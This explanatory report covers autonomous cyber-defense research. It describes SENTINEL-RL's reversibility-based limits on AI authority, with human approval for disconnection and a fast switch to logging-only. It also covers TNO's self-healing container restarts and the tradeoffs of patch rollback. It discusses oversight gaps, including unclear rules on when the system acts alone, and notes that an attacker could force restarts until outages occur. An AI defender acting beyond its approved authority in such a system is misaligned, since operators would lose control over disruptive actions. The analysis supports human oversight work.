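*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a research system from Indiana University that uses reversibility to set its level of authority. The system looks for intruders who move between computers with stolen accounts. If one machine starts more than 25 logins in ten seconds, a small learned model examines the machines around it and chooses which evidence to gather next. It must consult at least two sources before giving a verdict. A language model then explains the verdict to an analyst, and another checks that the evidence supports it.

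The system can gather data freely. It can carry out reversible containment, such as quarantining a mailbox, once the checking model agrees. Disconnecting a computer or part of the network requires a person's approval. Reconnecting a computer is technically easy, so this rule is sensibly based on an action's consequences as well as its reversibility. For every action, the system must write a script that reverses it.

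Before acting, the system tries the change on a simplified copy of the network. The test could reveal, for example, that isolating a server would cut off the only working DNS server, which other machines need to find one another. Administrators can also reduce the whole system to rule-based logging in under a minute.

Vallabhaneni and colleagues tested a detection model on login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory that included staged attacks. On eight days of data that the model hadn't seen, 91% of its alarms were correct, and it caught 87% of the attack events. An earlier detector caught 99% of the events, and 86% of its alarms were correct. Recommendations reached the analyst's screen in a median of 6.3 seconds, and writing the explanation took 60% of that time.

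The paper reports no test of the network copy or the reversal scripts, so we can learn little from its results about undoing mistakes. The tests also didn't measure how well the system chooses a containment action, because the learned model only gathered evidence and gave verdicts. If it had acted on every alarm, about one action in 11 would have been a mistake. A reversal script can also fail because of the action it is meant to reverse. For example, a script meant to reconnect a computer won't work if it has to be sent over the connection the defender cut.

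The paper is also inconsistent about when the system can act on its own. One part allows reversible containment without human approval, while another requires approval for any change to the infrastructure. An operator would have to decide which rule applies before using the system, since the two carry very different risks.

### Restarting from a clean copy

Another approach is to discard a compromised program and start a fresh one. TNO, a Dutch research organization, has built software that does this for web applications. *Evaluating autonomous self-healing against persistent cyber-attacks* (Gijsen, Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues, 2026) reports how it performed under repeated attacks.

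The application runs in containers under Kubernetes, a program that sends each container a regular test message and restarts any that don't respond. TNO's software intercepts these messages. If it detects a break-in followed by malicious code, it withholds the response, and Kubernetes replaces the container with a clean copy. This removes anything the intruder left in memory or temporary files.

The researchers ran two kinds of attack against a deliberately vulnerable application. They did ten runs of each kind and made the attack twice in every run. The software detected and wiped all of them. Detecting the first attack in a run took three to four seconds on average, and restarting took nine to ten.

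Gijsen and colleagues also modeled an application with four copies that share the work. On average, at least three stayed clean and available, even against an attacker who broke in within a minute and spread to another copy within 15 seconds. This required checks every three seconds against that attacker, but only every 18 seconds against a slower one. The researchers didn't build the four-copy version, and they wrote the attack scripts by hand instead of using an AI attacker that adapts.

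After five restarts during the repeated attacks, Kubernetes began to delay further ones, as it normally does for programs that keep crashing. The researchers saw the same behavior on a commercial platform for programmable controllers. An attacker could presumably trigger restarts until the delays caused an outage. TNO's software also ignored repeats of the same attack technique for 60 seconds, because its designers wanted to prevent overreaction.

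Ten seconds is a short interruption for a website with three other copies running. Most pumps and turbines have no such spares, so the results apply better to a utility's customer website than to its controllers. Gijsen and colleagues also conclude that the person responsible must be able to switch the software to monitoring-only mode immediately and to return it to an approved configuration.

### When rollback restores the flaw

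A rollback can bring back the flaw that an attacker is using. TNO's clean copy contains the same vulnerability as the copy it replaces, and its researchers acknowledge that the cycle of attack and restart could continue indefinitely. Mechanical Phish's mistaken reversions in 2016 also restored original flaws. A snapshot taken after a break-in may also contain the intruder's tools.

*Microsoft Rushes Emergency Windows 11 Patches After Record Patch Tuesday* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Microsoft's September 2026 security updates caused problems with Remote Desktop, which staff use to control computers from elsewhere, and with Hyper-V, which runs virtual machines. *Microsoft Issues Emergency Windows Fix After Patch Tuesday Chaos* (Harper, 2026) puts the number of security updates in the release at 974. Windows bundles many fixes together, so an administrator who removed the bundle to get Remote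 Desktop working would have reopened every flaw it had closed on that machine. Microsoft's emergency update offered a way to repair the fault and keep the fixes.

If no corrected patch is available yet, the utility has to compare the loss from keeping the faulty patch with the loss from removing it. Suppose a broken control-center server would cost $500,000 by the time a corrected patch arrives. Under the earlier figures for attacks, rolling back is cheaper unless the chance of an attack in that period exceeds about 17%. The chance will usually be lower than that, but not when attackers are already using the flaw against similar companies. Staff can reduce the risk by disabling the vulnerable service or blocking outside connections to it before they restore the old version.

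Some devices refuse to install older firmware so that an attacker can't bring back a known flaw, but this also prevents the owner from undoing a bad update. A reasonable compromise is to allow automatic fallback during a short trial and block the old version only after staff have confirmed that the new one works. The trial must be long enough to cover the equipment's normal range of work, and staff should keep the vulnerable service blocked until the trial ends.
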